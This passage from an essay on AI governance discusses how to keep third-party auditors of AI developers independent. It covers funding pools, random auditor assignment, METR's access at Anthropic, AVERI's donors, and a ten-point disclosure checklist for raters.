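The companies also didn't agree on what "independent" means. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it checks, or might accept a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Her firm sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform one, but her examples are realistic. The Accord would still be an improvement for a company that had never let an outsider examine its controls.

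### Who should choose the auditor?

An auditor that earns $20 million of its $25 million in revenue from one developer could lose 80% of its income by writing a harsh report. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about financial dependence. It proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Philanthropists have paid for much of the independent testing so far, but their donations are unpredictable and too small for the job.

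A fund helps only if the companies can't direct the money to the auditors they like. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports the rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Someone other than the companies could assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms, for a fixed fee.

Pollution auditing offers good evidence for keeping raters independent of the companies they rate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit,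 and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers made several changes at once, so the improvement may have come from the rechecks as much as from the random assignment. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also simpler than judging an AI developer's controls, and there may be only a few firms that can judge those controls. If there were three qualified auditors, random assignment would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but each auditor would soon expect to audit the same developer again.

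Another option is an industry body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. The talks followed an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as a model. That body regulates American brokers and is funded by their fees, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Without similar government oversight, members of an AI version would just be examining one another.

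Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This would let them see training and internal incidents, which a rater without that access could not. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them.

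METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and social ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few skilled people. Anthropic's power to withdraw access is more worrying. A contract could require the company to give six months' notice before withdrawing it, and allow METR to publish its reasons for leaving. Evaluators would then risk something by staying silent, as would the company by sending them away.

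Similar ties exist among the people designing the audits. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to get every leading AI developer audited by outsiders. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Those employees may want tougher audits because they have seen the problems at work. They may also own shares, so AVERI's readers should know which companies these donors work for.

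Desai recommends that auditors disclose commercial relationships before starting an audit, use defined criteria and submit to independent reviews of their work. She also describes a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter, which is sensible given how quickly developers replace their models. She cautions that smaller developers must be able to afford all of this.

### A disclosure checklist

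Readers can ask any rater these questions, whether it grades charities or AI developers. A rater that can't answer them may still be right, but its grades need more support from other sources.

1. Who funds the rater, and what share comes from the largest funder? A named donor who provides 10% is less of a concern than an anonymous one who provides 60%.
2. Does it receive anything from the organisations it rates? This includes fees for seals, contest sponsorship and free use of models, as well as cash.
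3. Do its founders, directors or reviewers have shares, jobs or board seats at a rated organisation? The answer should appear beside the grade, with the names.
4. Does it sell services to rated organisations? If so, it should mark its clients in the results and explain who checks their scores.
5. Does it campaign on related issues? It should identify any measure that rewards agreement with its views and show the ranking without it.
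6. Who chose the measures? If rated organisations helped, readers should be able to see what they asked for.
7. What did the rater leave out, and which version of a model or policy did it examine? A narrow test can be accurate and still miss the main danger.
8. Who saw the results before publication, and which scores changed afterwards? Each change should come with the evidence for it.
9. Could a rated organisation block publication or cut off the rater's access? The relevant terms of the contract should be public.
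10. Where does the rater list its past mistakes and changes of method? An empty list from a rater that has published hundreds of grades probably means that nobody has been keeping one.
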